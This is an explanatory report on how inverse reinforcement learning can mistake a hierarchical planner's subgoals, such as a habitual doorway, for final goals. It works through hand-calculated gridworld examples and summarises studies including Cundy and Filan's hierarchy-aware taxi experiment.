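# When inverse reinforcement learning mistakes subgoals for final goals

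## Options, flat planning and inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour of a person, animal or machine and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses. In reward learning, the aim is to learn the reward function itself, as when an economist studies preferences. In apprenticeship learning, a machine uses the inferred reward to choose its own actions. The machine could instead copy the observed actions, but with the reward it can compute new behaviour when its environment changes.

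Suppose that someone always walks through the same door on the way to the kitchen, although another door would often be quicker. This person probably plans in routines, with one for getting to the door and another for getting from the door to the kitchen. The door matters only because the first routine ends there. It is a subgoal, or waypoint, which is a state that the agent aims for because it helps to reach something else. An observer who assumes that the person weighs every step may instead conclude that the person likes the door.

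### Decision processes and options

The standard model of a problem like the walk to the kitchen is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the squares of floor on which the walker can stand), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for each action in each state. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent arrived there.

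A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s and follow π]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and Q* stands for its action values.

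Each action in an MDP lasts one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to represent longer courses of action. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For "go to the doorway", the starting states are all the squares of the room, the policy follows a shortest path to the doorway, and the stopping probability is 0 inside the room and 1 at the doorway. The option ends at the doorway, its termination state, and the agent chooses again. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

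A flat planner chooses a single action at every step, while a hierarchical planner can also choose options. Options are attractive mainly because they reduce computation, as Sutton and colleagues showed in a gridworld of four rooms joined by hallways. They computed values in repeated sweeps, updating each state's value from the values of the states that could follow it. With single actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one square per sweep. With eight options for walking to the hallways, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps. The goal in that test was itself a hallway, which favoured the options. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, and the planner needed single actions for the last part.

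People face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) give the example of a person crossing a city, who chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport rather than comparing every path their body could physically take.

### Inferring a reward by inverting a model of planning

To infer rewards from actions, an observer must assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The observer can then compute how probable each candidate reward function makes the observed behaviour, and favour the candidates that make it more probable. In this sense, IRL inverts a model of planning. If the model is wrong, usually only the reward function can be adjusted to fit the behaviour, so an error about how the agent plans can lead to an error about what it wants.

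The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The parameter β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. With β = 1, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an action as an alternative whose value is 2 lower. Some versions replace Q* with values that account for the agent's own future mistakes, as Cundy and Filan do. They also cite Ortega and Braun's theoretical argument that a Boltzmann policy is the best an agent can do if it starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy to find out which are good.

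Bayesian IRL combines this model with Bayes' rule. For a set D of observed state–action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π_i [exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i; R)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s_i, a′; R))]

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to R before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced the method in 2007, collect the denominators into one normalising constant. Writing the denominators out shows that each observed action counts as evidence relative to the actions the agent could have taken instead.

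Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, so the result is a distribution over them. In a small example from the same paper, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its best action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour, so the result depends heavily on the prior. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low reward and a few, the goals, have high reward. Under this prior, a doorway that many paths cross could easily be mistaken for a goal.

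Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. When the dynamics are deterministic, the formula is

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) adds up the features of the states along it, θ contains the reward for each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list the assumptions of this basic form: a reward that is linear in the features, and dynamics that are deterministic and known to the learner. The learner then looks for the θ that maximises the log-likelihood of the observed trajectories. There is no separate β, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect. Under this model a route that costs four units more than another is about 55 times less likely. If the agent nevertheless takes the costlier route again and again,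 the learner can improve the fit by adding reward somewhere along it.

### What a flat learner assumes

According to Cundy and Filan, most current IRL work builds on the Bayesian and maximum-entropy frameworks. In their standard forms, both are flat, meaning they assume that the agent follows one stationary policy over single actions, with one noise level throughout.

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time or depend on what the agent did or saw earlier. This lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. A hierarchical planner generally breaks this assumption, even when its options and its rule for choosing among them depend only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of two options, picking up an object and putting it down, which may require different movements from the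 same intermediate position. The agent's movement there depends on which option it started earlier, which the observer cannot see.

The other two assumptions fail as well. In Cundy and Filan's model, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The option may then run with its own, larger β, because walking to a familiar place is a well-practised skill and so less noisy than choosing where to go. A flat learner has to fit both the choice and the walk with a single β. It also counts ten steps to a doorway as ten factors in the likelihood, as if the person had considered the alternatives ten times and headed for the door every time, when all ten steps may follow from one decision. Flat IRL can therefore place a reward on a doorway that the agent only passes through.

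Assuming flat planning causes problems for a learner when an agent that plans with options behaves differently from a flat planner. If the two always behaved the same way, the learner would be wrong about how the agent decides but would still predict its actions correctly, so the error would matter little.

### Why a hierarchical planner can fall short

An agent that plans with options can do worse than the best flat planner even when its reward is correct, because it commits to each option once it starts and can choose only from the options it has.

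Sutton and colleagues used a navigation task on an open plane to illustrate how committing to options can lengthen a path. The agent has to get from a start to a goal in as few steps as possible, using seven landmarks, each with a controller that heads straight for it from anywhere within a certain distance. The best plan that follows every controller to its end takes 600 steps. If the agent can switch controllers at any step, and does so whenever switching has a higher value than carrying on, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. They also proved that interrupting options in this way never lowers the agent's expected return. The best path using single steps instead of controllers takes 425. The agent that interrupts its options still takes 49 more steps than this because it can only head for landmarks, and because it chooses between them using values calculated as if it would complete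 each leg.

A missing routine can make even an agent that is free to reconsider perform worse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes an agent that has a trained skill for opening doors and encounters a stuck one. The door needs an unusual push and jiggle, which the agent could produce through single movements but which is not part of the skill. Similarly, Cundy and Filan's city traveller, choosing between a taxi and walking, may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, although that might be fastest. They point out that one would not want an algorithm to infer from this that the traveller enjoys sitting in taxis.

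Liu and Jing's *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) separates two losses that are partly mixed together in the 600-step and 474-step figures: the loss from committing to each subtask when the agent acts, and the loss from having learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would commit. Liu and Jing take two versions of the agent's rule for choosing subtasks, one optimal for commitment and one optimal for choosing afresh at every step, and run each version both ways.

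Their gridworld has a large obstacle in the middle, which leaves two corridors from the start to the goal. The left route takes 12 steps and the right route 14, and every step costs 1. Each route begins with a corner cell that, half the time, carries the agent further along, by two cells on the left and eight on the right. The agent moves by choosing subgoals exactly five steps away, and it always has two options. The expected returns are as follows.

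| Rule for choosing subgoals | Commits to each subgoal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Trained for choosing again | −14 | −8 |

The agent that trained for commitment goes left. If the corner cell carries it forward, it lands one cell past its current subgoal and walks back to touch it before continuing, so the walk takes 12 steps whether or not the jump occurs. If the same agent may choose again at every step, it continues from where it landed and finishes in 10 steps half the time, for an average of 11. An agent that trained for choosing again goes right. It steps in and out of the corner cell until the cell carries it to the far end of the corridor, which takes 8 steps on average. If that agent has to commit, it walks back from the far end to a subgoal halfway along after a jump, and it takes 14 steps whether or not the jump occurs.

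Commitment in action therefore adds one step (−12 against −11), and training for commitment adds another three (−11 against −8). In this gridworld, −8 is also the best that any flat planner could achieve, so the limited choice of subgoals does no harm by itself.

The agent that scores −12 matters most for IRL. It aims only to reach the goal quickly, but in half of its runs it overshoots a cell, turns round and steps onto that cell before going on. Turning back is a mistake under the true reward because it adds two steps. A flat learner can treat it as noise, but if the agent turns back every time the jump occurs, a small reward on the cell explains the behaviour better. The table also suggests that a list of the agent's subgoals would not be enough to correct this inference. All four agents have the same reward and subgoals, but they differ in which corridor they take and how they respond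 to a jump. An observer would also need to know when the agent reconsiders and which way of acting it had trained for.

The gridworld is a constructed example, but both losses also appear when agents learn their options. In a version of the four-room task with eight options, where one move in three may slip to a random neighbouring cell, Liu and Jing's baseline agents took 28.9 steps on average when they committed to an option and 23.4 when they chose again at every step. Agents that had also trained for choosing again took 16.8. Training was limited and the policies are not exact optima, so some of the difference may reflect incomplete learning. Liu and Jing prove the order of the four returns for hierarchies with two levels, and give a counterexample with more levels in which choosing again from the top makes the agent do worse.

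### Pseudo-reward and costs on the way

A common way to create an option is to pick a subgoal and train a policy to reach it, using a pseudo-reward for completing that subtask. Klissarov and colleagues, who prefer the term "option reward", stress that this signal is internal to the option and distinct from the reward that the environment provides. An agent's terminal reward is its reward for what it wants for its own sake, not reward that arrives at the end of an episode. The pseudo-reward for "go to the doorway" favours getting there, even though the terminal reward may give the doorway no value. Brains appear to register subgoals in a somewhat similar way, which leaves open whether people value them.

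Subgoals are typically bottlenecks, such as a hallway between two rooms, and the pseudo-reward is typically −1 for every step until the agent arrives. An option trained on that signal alone learns the shortest path and ignores the real reward along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows this effect in a two-room gridworld. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of +1. Each step in a field between the start and the hallway gives −1, and steps elsewhere give 0. The shortest-path option goes straight through the field.

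Their alternative is a reward-respecting subtask. The option is trained on the real reward along the way plus a stopping value, which is the estimated value of the state where it ends, with a bonus if that state is the hallway. This option still goes to the hallway, but it goes round the field. With it, the planner found the value of the start state much faster than with single actions alone, whereas the shortest-path option made planning slower. The planner reached the optimal policy in every case, because it could always fall back on single actions. An agent with less time to plan might well settle for the shortest-path option and lose reward by crossing the field.

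An observer who saw such an agent cross the field, without knowing the penalty for crossing it, could conclude that the agent doesn't mind the field, or that it wants to reach the hallway badly enough to put up with the field. Both conclusions are wrong. The agent was following a routine trained without regard to the penalty, but the observer can't tell this from the crossing alone.

The size of the bonus also affects the path. The experimenters trained the hallway option with bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 1 the option avoids the field, at 10 its behaviour is intermediate, and at 100 it again takes the shortest path, because the bonus outweighs any penalty on the way. Each of these options is trained to be optimal for the real reward plus a bonus for stopping at the hallway. If a flat learner were given only the walk to the hallway and inferred a large reward there, it would capture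 the option's training objective quite accurately but misidentify the agent's own reward for the hallway, which is zero.

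## A detour through a familiar doorway, worked by hand

The doorway mistake is easiest to follow on a grid small enough to calculate by hand. The grid below and every number fitted to it are this report's own, not from a published experiment. The centre cell is blocked, so a walker has to go round it on one side or the other. Each cell's label gives its column, then its row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
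|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1,1) | near door (2,1) | goal (3,1) |
| Row 2 | start (1,2) | blocked | (3,2) |
| Row 3 | (1,3) | familiar door D (2,3) | (3,3) |

Each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route from the start to the goal passes through (1,1) and the near door and takes 3 steps. The long route, through (1,3), D, (3,3) and (3,2), takes 5. The demonstrator, the agent whose walks the learner observes, has the option "go to D" and takes the long route on 90% of its walks. It gets no extra reward for reaching D, and from there it follows the shortest path to the goal.

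### Fitting a bonus to one pair of cells

Many combinations of a reward function and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out. The learner here assumes one way of planning, the maximum-entropy model with β = 1. It compares the two simple paths, which are the paths that enter no cell twice. It may also add a doorway bonus x, an extra reward that the walker collects once for entering D. The long route is then worth x − 5 and the direct route −3, so the probability of the long route is

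P(long) = exp(x − 5) / [exp(x − 5) + exp(−3)] = 1 / [1 + exp(2 − x)]

With x = 0 the model predicts the long route 12% of the time, but the demonstrator takes it 90% of the time.

To close this gap, the learner changes x in whichever direction makes the observed walks more probable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a simple rule for the direction and strength of the change. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward on a feature is the number of times the feature occurs in the observed behaviour minus the number of times the model expects it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the rule. If the feature is "enters D", the gradient is observed visits minus expected visits per walk, which at x = 0 is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. Because the gradient is positive,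 the learner raises the bonus.

| Bonus x | Predicted share of long routes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.17 |
| 4.20 | 90% | 0 |
| 6 | 98% | −0.08 |

The fit is best where the gradient is zero. Setting P(long) to 0.9 gives exp(x − 2) = 9, so x = 2 + ln 9 ≈ 4.20. Of this bonus, 2 offsets the two extra steps, and the remaining 2.20 raises the odds of taking the long route from even to nine to one. For other values of β, x = 2 + (ln 9)/β, so a learner that assumes less noise infers a smaller bonus, but never one below 2.

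This learner infers a reward for entering D that outweighs four steps of effort, though the true reward is zero. The error can't be detected from the fit, because the model now reproduces the demonstrator's two routes in exactly the right proportions. Unlike some added rewards, which leave the best behaviour unchanged, this one makes the long route better than the short one.

A bonus of 4.20 on (1,3), (3,3) or (3,2) fits the data as well as the same bonus on D. The long route enters each of these four cells once and the direct route enters none of them, so they all have the same gradient of 0.78. The two cells on the direct route, (1,1) and the near door, have a gradient of −0.78, because the demonstrator enters them on 10% of its walks, compared with 88% under the model. A penalty of 4.20 on either would also fit. In general, any set of rewards fits if its total along the long route exceeds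 its total along the direct route by 4.20.

A learner that gives every cell its own reward, starts them all at zero and follows the gradient spreads the difference evenly. It ends with about +0.70 on each of the four cells of the long route and −0.70 on each of the two cells of the direct route. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a task where a point moves across a plane: the maximum-entropy baseline, adversarial IRL, learned high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else. From one pair of cells, then, a learner without further assumptions would infer that the demonstrator likes one side of the block, but not that the doorway matters more than the cells next to it.

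### How a shared doorway attracts the reward

The choice narrows if the learner also sees the demonstrator travel between three other pairs of cells, again going through D nine times in ten.

| Walk | Cells entered on the way through D, before the goal | Steps through D | Steps the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) → (3,1) | (1,3), D, (3,3), (3,2) | 5 | 3 |
| (3,2) → (1,1) | (3,3), D, (1,3), (1,2) | 5 | 3 |
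| (1,3) → (3,1) | D, (3,3), (3,2) | 4 | 4 |
| (3,3) → (1,1) | D, (1,3), (1,2) | 4 | 4 |

D is the only cell entered on all four routes. Its neighbours (1,3) and (3,3) are each the starting cell of one walk, and being in a starting cell is no evidence of the choice of route, because the walker stands there whichever way it goes. With no bonus anywhere, the gradients summed over one walk of each kind are 2.36 for D and 1.96 for each neighbour.

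If the learner may reward only one cell, it does best with a bonus of about 3.57 on D. The model then predicts the route through D 83% of the time for the two walks where it is a detour, and 97% for the two where it is not. The best single bonus on (3,3) is about 3.82, but with it the model still predicts an even split for the walk that starts there. After ten walks of each kind, the observations are about 20 times as probable under the best bonus on D as under the best bonus on either neighbour. A learner that prefers few rewarded cells therefore picks D.

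The result depends on that preference. Without it, the learner can match all four 90% rates exactly by putting a reward of 2 on each of D's neighbours and only 0.20 on D. But preferences for few or small rewards are common in practice. Ramachandran and Amir's prior for planning problems is one example. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method whose side effect is similar to a penalty on the total size of the rewards. Such a penalty favours a reward on D, because that single reward helps to explain every walk.

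Designers of hierarchical agents use nearly the same evidence to find subgoals. According to *HIRL* (2016), a method for learning rewards in tasks with several stages, McGovern and Barto built subgoals from states that successful policies visit often. A state that many good routes share is a sensible place to end an option. Flat IRL treats the demonstrator's visits to such a state as evidence about its reward.

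Frequent visits alone, however, are not enough for a state to attract reward. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that has to reach certain positions before it can enter a narrow parking space. Its gradient at each state is again the difference between the demonstrator's visits and the model's. If every way of parking passes through a position once, a model that parks visits it as often as the demonstrator does, and the difference is zero. The same would be true of the only door to a room. D, by contrast, attracts reward because the walker could have avoided it and usually didn't.

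In all four walks, the route that avoids D passes through the near door, so a penalty of 3.57 on the near door fits the walks exactly as well as a bonus of 3.57 on D. A learner that allows penalties therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator likes D or dislikes the near door.

A walk from (1,1) to (1,3) would distinguish the bonus from the penalty. The short way takes 2 steps and passes neither door, while the long way takes 6 and passes both. The model predicts the long way 39% of the time with the bonus and about 0.05% of the time with the penalty. The real demonstrator would always go the short way, because even its option "go to D" leads down the left-hand column and reaches (1,3) before D. This evidence would count against the bonus but push the learner towards the penalty, which is just as wrong.

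### If the bonus pays on every entry

So far the walker could collect the bonus only once. In a standard MDP, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the walker collects the bonus every time it enters D. A repeatable bonus is much harder to reconcile with a walker that visits D and then leaves.

Without discounting, a detour through D that adds k steps is worth taking only if x ≥ k. Once at D, the walker can step to a neighbouring cell and back, which takes two steps and earns x. If the detour adds at least two steps, then x ≥ k ≥ 2, so the walker loses nothing by stepping off and back. It then faces the same choice at D, so each further round is also at least as good as going on. If x is greater than 2, every round increases the total reward, and the best plan is never to reach the goal. A bonus below 2 can't justify the detour even if the walker plans to collect it several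 times, because every extra round reduces the total.

The condition "two steps or more" covers every real detour on a grid. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each step changes the colour, so the lengths of any two routes between the same cells differ by an even number. A real detour therefore adds at least two steps.

Discounting might seem to offer a way out, since it gives the walker a reason to reach the goal soon. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that entering the goal earns +20 in place of the step cost, the values Cundy and Filan used in their model of Wikipedia players. A walk that enters the goal on step k is then worth

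−10 + 30 × 0.9^(k−1)

which is 14.30 for the direct route and 9.68 for the long one. The walker enters D on its second step, so the bonus adds 0.9x to the long route. The detour is worth taking if 9.68 + 0.9x ≥ 14.30, which means x ≥ 5.13.

At D the walker is 3 steps from the goal, so going straight on is worth 14.30. If it steps off D and back first, it collects a bonus on the second step from then and enters the goal on the fifth. That is worth 9.68 + 0.9x. The comparison is the same as before, so the threshold is again 5.13.

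The two thresholds coincide here because the detour adds exactly two steps. For the general case, let d be the number of steps on the direct route, m the number from the start to D, and n the number from D to the goal. The conditions are

- for the detour to be worth taking: x ≥ 30(γ^(d−m) − γ^n)
- for stepping off D and back to be worth it: x ≥ 30(γ^(n−2) − γ^n)

A detour of at least two steps means m + n ≥ d + 2, so d − m ≤ n − 2. Because γ is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger number, so the first threshold is at least as high as the second. A bonus large enough to make the walker detour to D is therefore also large enough to keep it there.

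In a perfectly rational flat model, therefore, no repeatable bonus can make the detour strictly better than the direct route and still let the walker leave D. The most it can produce is a tie. At x = 2 without discounting, the direct route, the detour and the detour with any number of extra rounds at D are all equally good, so the model permits the observed behaviour but gives no reason to expect it. Ziebart and colleagues note the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. The proof does not apply to the walks from (1,3) and (3,3), where both ways round take 4 steps. There, without discounting, any bonus between 0 and 2 makes the route through D strictly better and still lets the walker leave.

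Collecting the same reward repeatedly can also distort methods that look for subgoals directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) examines a model that assigns a probability to each possible subgoal location. The model gave some cells in the corners and along the upper border high probabilities that the demonstrations did not justify. An agent heading for one of these cells would hit it repeatedly, so its actions had high values, and the model assigns higher probabilities to actions with higher values.

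### What a learner infers instead

A learner that sees the demonstrator visit D and leave can fit this behaviour in three main ways while still assuming flat planning. It can treat part of the behaviour as noise, let the bonus be collected only once, or assign low penalties to the cells along the route.

**Noise.** The learner can keep the repeatable bonus and treat the departure from D as a mistake, but large mistakes are improbable. Under Bayesian IRL's model of single actions, with β = 1 and the discounted rewards above, the bonus must be 5.59 to make the first step towards D nine times as likely as the first step the other way. With that bonus, a walker that has left D and reached (3,3) should turn back 92% of the time. The demonstrator never turns back there, so the bonus that explains its first step makes a later step very unlikely.

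The maximum-entropy model runs into a different problem once it includes walks with loops. There are so many possible loops through D that their total weight becomes infinite at a bonus of about 1.15, even though each round trip still has a negative net reward. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen in problems without discounting, even when all rewards are negative. The learner can still match the observed average of 0.9 visits per walk, with a bonus of only 0.57, but it predicts the wrong behaviour. Under the fitted model, only 39% of walks enter D, and those that do enter it 2.3 times on average, whereas the demonstrator enters D once on 90% of its walks.

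If the walker gets the bonus only the first time it enters D, it has no reason to stay there. But the reward then depends on the past, so the state has to record whether the walker has already been to D, which doubles the number of states from 8 to 16. A learner can get the same effect without this record by leaving looping paths out of the comparison, as the first calculation did.

Ziebart and colleagues did something similar for practical reasons when they modelled the choices of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They compared each remaining trip only with a limited class of reasonably good paths, which made the calculation faster and limited the role of cycles. These choices are sensible for modelling taxi trips, but in a problem like the one on the grid they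 would hide the main symptom of a false doorway bonus, because the model could no longer predict that the walker keeps returning to D.

**Low-penalty cells.** We can also forbid the learner to use bonuses. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which fits the routes of Google Maps users on a network of 200 million states, defines the reward for each move between road segments as zero or negative. It also removes trips that contain loops. With no positive rewards, visiting a place can't raise a route's total reward, so the most the learner can do to favour a place is set the reward for moving there to zero.

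On the grid, making D free saves one step, but the detour adds two. Two free cells on the long route would make the routes equal, and a rational walker needs at least three to prefer the long one. If all four cells between the start and the goal on the long route are free, that route costs 1 and the direct route still costs 3. The model with β = 1 then predicts the long route 88% of the time, which is nearly the observed rate. The walker also never gains anything by stepping back and forth.

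The learner now treats one whole side of the block as easy to walk, so it is wrong about four cells rather than one. It can instead add a penalty of 4.20 to the near door and reach 90% exactly. Cundy and Filan gave their learner explanations of the first kind in a simulated taxi task, where up to five cells could be free to enter. They suggest reading such cells as areas with little traffic or streets the driver enjoys.

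### Signs that an agent is using options

One behavioural sign of options is that an agent makes a detour to a place, visits it once and leaves. Two other signs, both of which a flat model gets wrong, are differences in precision and in direction.

Precision differs because an option can have its own, larger β. In their fitted model of Wikipedia players, Cundy and Filan used β = 0.4 for choosing between options and β = 3.0 for moving inside them. A new walker on the grid, with these values but without the 90% habit or discounting, chooses between the direct route and a route through D that is two steps longer. With β = 0.4, it takes the longer route 31% of the time because it chooses carelessly, even though it prefers the shorter one. Once it has passed D, turning back at any cell would add two steps, and with β = 3.0 it avoids this mistake 99.8% of the time.

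If a flat learner sets its single β to 3 to fit the precise steps after D, it predicts that the walker will choose the longer route about once in 400 walks. The walker actually chooses it on almost one walk in three. The learner can remove the discrepancy by adding a one-off bonus of 1.73 on D, so the difference in precision produces a doorway bonus even though the walker usually takes the direct route. If the learner instead keeps β at 0.4, it needs no bonus to explain the choice of route, but it predicts that the walker will turn back on nearly a third of the steps after D.

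Walks of different lengths can expose the false bonus. With β = 3 and a bonus of 1.73, the flat model predicts that the walker will go through D 99% of the time when both routes are equally long, and almost never when the detour adds four steps. The real figures are 50% and 17%. The walker's choices change more gradually with the length of the detour than the model predicts, as one would expect from careless choosing.

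Uneven precision can have causes other than options, so it does not prove that an agent uses them. A person who looks further ahead at some moments than at others could also seem careful in one place and careless in another. Kim and colleagues built a learner that lets the number of steps a person looks ahead vary by situation, with no options in the model. They tested it on people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of unseen actions in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for standard adversarial IRL.

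The direction in which an agent crosses a cell is stronger evidence. Suppose the original demonstrator has to get from (1,3) to (1,1), two steps up the left-hand column. If it starts "go to D" first, it steps right to D. The shortest way from D to the goal leads back through (1,3), which the demonstrator now leaves upwards. It has crossed the same cell in two directions while its goal stayed the same.

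A stationary policy has to use the same probabilities on both visits to (1,3). If it steps towards D with probability p and upwards with probability 1 − p, the probability of stepping towards D on the first visit and upwards on the second is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Even at the best value, p = ½, and with no mistakes elsewhere, the model predicts that half of the walks miss D altogether and a quarter visit it twice or more. A demonstrator that always starts with "go to D" visits it exactly once. Under the flat learner's model, the walker's choice at (1,3) looks random, although it is completely regular once one knows which option the walker is following.

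Sutton and colleagues call this behaviour semi-Markov. The action can depend on what has happened since the current option began, but not on anything earlier. To predict the walk above, a learner only needs to know whether the demonstrator is still on its way to D.

A one-off bonus requires almost the same record, namely whether the walker has already been to D. Before the first visit, the bonus draws the walker to the right. Afterwards only the goal matters, so the walker goes up. The change of direction therefore rules out a flat model with a repeatable bonus and a stationary policy, but a flat model with a one-off bonus can reproduce it exactly. To tell that model from an agent with options, an observer would have to see how the agent's choices change with the length of the detour, or when the map changes.

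## A taxi driver who routes through landmarks

In a 2018 workshop paper, Cundy and Filan built a learner that allows for options and compared it with a flat learner on the same simulated demonstrations. This appears to be the earliest direct test of its kind. The closest earlier work they cite, by Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum in 2016, also infers goals and subgoals from behaviour, but it treats the hierarchy as part of the task. In Cundy and Filan's model, the hierarchy is a shortcut the planner uses, and it can lead to worse routes than the task requires.

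### The driver's routines

The test problem comes from Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). A taxi moves on a 5×5 grid with a few walls and four landmarks, R, G, B and Y (red, green, blue and yellow). The passenger's starting landmark and destination landmark are both random. The driver can move one cell in any of four directions, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. In Cundy and Filan's version, the reward is −1 for each move, −10 for a pickup or putdown in the wrong place, and +20 for a successful delivery, which ends the episode. A state records the taxi's cell, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

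Dietterich used the problem to show how routines speed up learning. He divided the task into getting the passenger and delivering them, and both parts use the same routine for driving to a given landmark. These routines are exact parts of the best policy, so a driver loses nothing by using them. Cundy and Filan wanted a driver whose skills are useful but imperfect, so they gave the driver options that end in cells near the landmarks. They imagine a driver who works in the cell just east of B and finds it easiest to reach B by driving to work and then going one cell west.

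Passing through a cell next to the destination adds zero or two moves. Dietterich counts seven moves for the direct trip from R to B. The trip takes nine moves through the workplace, which Cundy and Filan call B₁.

The driver may still prefer the longer route because it is reliable. When comparing routes, the driver accounts for mistakes it might make later. With β = 0.8, the setting Cundy and Filan report for one of their tests, the driver is about five times as likely to make a good move as a move worth 2 less. Even with only one such alternative at each step, the driver would make seven good moves in a row only about 28% of the time. The driver makes no mistakes while following an option with a fixed policy, and that can be worth two extra moves.

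The learner knows the map, the passenger's destination and most of the rewards. It only has to infer which cells, at most five, the driver can enter without a penalty. Cundy and Filan put the number of possible reward functions at about 6.7 million, but they count each ordering of the same cells separately. Without the duplicates there are 68,406.

The prior gives equal probability to each number of free cells from zero to five, so the reward function with no free cells starts with a probability of 1 in 6. If the prior also gives equal probability to all sets of the same size, a particular pair of free cells starts at 1 in 1,800 and a particular set of five at about 1 in 319,000.

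### Adding up the hidden choices

The learner sees the driver's moves but not which options the driver chose. If the taxi drives to B₁, the driver may have chosen "go to B₁" once, chosen every move separately, or made a few single moves before starting the option.

Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL), adds up all these possibilities. For a candidate reward function R, the probability of the observed moves is

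P(moves | R) = Σ_i P(moves | option sequence i) × P(option sequence i | R)

The algorithm builds the list of option sequences by stepping through the observed path. At each state, it looks for every option that could have produced the next stretch of the path and ended at a later state on it. It appends that option to each sequence that reaches the current state. The first factor in the formula is the probability that the options in a sequence would produce exactly the observed moves. It is 1 for options with fixed policies that match the path, and less than 1 for options that are themselves noisy. The second factor is the same product as in flat Bayesian IRL, but with one term for each option instead of each action:

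P(option sequence | R) = Π_k [exp(β Q(s_k, o_k; R)) / Σ_o′ exp(β Q(s_k, o′; R))]

Here s_k is the state in which the driver makes its k-th choice, and o_k is the option it chooses, which may be a single move.

Suppose that the taxi makes three moves and arrives at B₁. At each of the three cells on the way, the driver chooses "go to B₁" with probability 0.5 and the single move in that direction with probability 0.2. Four sequences fit:

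| What the driver chose | Probability |
|---|---|
| The option at once | 0.5 |
| One move, then the option | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Two moves, then the option | 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Three moves | 0.2³ = 0.008 |

The total probability of the drive to B₁ is 0.628. Without the option, if the single-move probabilities were scaled up proportionally, each correct move would have a probability of 0.4, and the probability of making all three would be 0.064. The hierarchical model therefore makes the drive about ten times as probable without changing any reward.

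The list of sequences quickly becomes long. If the taxi passes m landmark cells, and the driver could have started the option for each one in n different places, Cundy and Filan count n^m sequences. Three landmarks with ten starting places each give 1,000. If an option may end in any cell, a path of k moves can be cut into options in at least 2^(k−1) ways, because the driver could have made a new choice at any point along it. That is 256 ways for nine moves and more than 500 million for 30. Cundy and Filan considered dropping improbable sequences while building the list, but they warn that this requires great confidence in the model of human behaviour, because a poor model would discard sequences that people follow.

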